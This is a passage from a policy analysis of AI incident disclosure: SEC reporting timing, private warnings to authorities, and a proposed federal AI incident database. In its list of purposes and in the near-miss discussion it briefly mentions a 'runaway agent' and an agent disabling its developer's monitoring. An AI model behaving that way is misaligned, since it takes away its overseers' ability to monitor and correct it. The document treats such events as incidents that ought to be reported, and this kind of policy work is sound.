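The case for the item would be stronger if companies reported less often. Hunton notes that the SEC has already taken comments on a proposal for semi-annual reporting. Under that system, the developer's next scheduled report might be five months away instead of seven weeks. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies should report important events more fully if they no longer have to report every quarter.

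### Telling governments first

The rules could instead keep the public report but require or reward a private one first. Some versions of this approach have a precedent or a sponsor, while others seem to be only theoretical.

| Change | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| A private report first, then a public one after a fixed period | The FCC's rule on stolen calling records had this structure. Nobody seems to have published a proposal to apply it to AI incidents. |
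| A pause in the deadline while officials consider a request for delay | Apparently only a logical option |
| A wider delay | The associations call the present one too narrow, but they ask for repeal instead of a new version. |
| Requests for delay from foreign authorities | The Canadian Bankers Association suggested this before the SEC adopted the rule. |
| Protection of private reports from use in lawsuits | Congress has provided this for cyber reports under CIRCIA. Extending it to all AI incidents seems to be only a logical option. |

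If a company had to publish 30 days after its private report, it could delay publication by reporting late. If the developer called the FBI on 1 March, it would have to publish by 31 March, but waiting until 6 March to call would give it five more days, until 5 April. It would be better to count the 30 days from the date the public report would otherwise be due, and to offer them only to companies that called promptly. The developer would then have until 10 April.

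This automatic delay would give companies a strong reason to call. In the earlier model, the delay would be worth $4.5 billion to the developer, twice the cost of the warning. Investors would bear much of the cost, because they would trade for up to 30 more days without knowing about the theft, even when secrecy helped nobody. The law could allow officials to end the delay early, but they would then have to review every case, and the main attraction of an automatic delay is that it doesn't depend on a quick decision.

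A smaller change would be to let a request for a delay pause the deadline for five business days unless the Attorney General refused sooner. The developer's deadline would move from Thursday 11 March to Thursday 18 March. The Dutch police would be ready on 16 March, so the pause would be long enough for their raid. Any company could delay disclosure by a week with a weak request, but the law could limit this by allowing only one pause for each incident and penalising requests made in bad faith.

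If foreign authorities could apply directly for a delay, the rule would also have to state whether danger to people abroad is a sufficient reason. The Attorney General would still need to decide each request, because a foreign government might use one to avoid embarrassment. This change would prevent some early US filings, but European law could still require a German or Dutch company to publish.

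Protecting private warnings to the government from use in lawsuits would make them safer for companies, without affecting the date of the public report. Companies would still need another reason to give a warning. Shareholders would lose little evidence if the protection covered only documents written for the government, as it does under CIRCIA. A broader protection might tempt companies to put their most damaging admissions only in the private report.

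*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, September 2026) reported that the authorities were expected to move forward with CIRCIA soon but that important details remained uncertain. CIRCIA's reporting duty, once it begins, will not cover accidents that involve no cyber incident.

### Matching reports to their purposes

Healey thinks attempts to harmonise the many cyber reporting rules will fail until governments tie each report to the decision it is meant to support. The table applies that idea to AI incidents.

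| Purpose of the report | Who needs it | How soon | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an attack or a runaway agent | Police and cyber agencies | Within hours | How it got in, where it may be now, and whom to call |
| Protect other possible victims | The organisations at risk, or the public if nobody can list them | As soon as they can act on it | What to check, repair or disconnect |
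| Inform investors | Everyone who trades the shares | Within days, unless publication is dangerous | The likely effect on the company |
| Learn from near misses | Technical institutes and other developers | Within weeks | What happened, why, and which safeguards failed |

Item 1.05 serves only the third purpose. A faster SEC filing would be a poor way to warn a hospital, since it need not include instructions for the hospital, and a private call to the FBI would do little to inform investors. Separate reports could each be shorter and better timed, though a company in the middle of an emergency would have to write more of them. Healey's complaint about the existing burden is a good reason to let agencies share one private form.

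The separation also limits what any reform of securities law can achieve. Companies have little reason to warn about near misses, and neither repealing Item 1.05 nor adding an AI item based on business effects would change that. Governments would need to ask for near-miss reports directly.

### Federal reporting and private companies

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, has proposed a federal database of AI incidents. Companies would have to report the most serious events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists the Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's institute for human-centred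 AI among the supporters of such a database.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Bloomberg Government that a sweeping requirement would be cumbersome and might produce little useful information. He would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make the policy hard to enact. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that a company that reports incidents and learns from them has evidence that it acted reasonably. But if a company reports a near miss and doesn't fix the problem, the report would help the other side in court, so a database would probably need some of CIRCIA's legal protections.

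A confidential version of this database could give governments information they do not receive now, without making an emergency public. But the Future Society would leave near-miss reporting voluntary. Mandatory reporting of a short list of near misses, such as an agent disabling its developer's monitoring, would give governments more of the information they lack.

Congress does not appear to be close to passing any bill that would create a general duty to report AI incidents. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which two senators introduced in 2024, would have set up a voluntary database that included near misses, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. Any bill now pending will also lapse in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

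A direct duty of this kind could apply to every large developer, whether or not its shares are listed. Strauss and colleagues would instead bring private developers under the SEC's rules by making it harder for them to stay private. In 2012, the JOBS Act raised the number of recorded shareholders at which a company must register with the SEC from 500 to either 2,000 in total or 500 who are not "accredited" investors (roughly, wealthy or professional ones). Employees paid in shares don't count, and a fund counts as one shareholder even if 300 people invest through it.

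The researchers want the SEC to count more employees and the people behind these funds. They also suggest requiring a company to register once it passes a limit on private fundraising, for example $1 billion over its lifetime or 250 shareholders. A leading AI developer would pass that limit almost immediately.

The case for this change is weaker than it was in October 2025, because Anthropic is now listed and xAI belongs to a listed company. The change would still matter for newer developers, and for OpenAI if its offering were delayed. But registration would require a company to publish its accounts and much else, while its incident reports would still cover only what was material to investors. Even if OpenAI had been registered, it would probably not have had to tell the SEC about the Medicare breach, whereas a direct duty to notify the victim's government could have required a warning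 in August.
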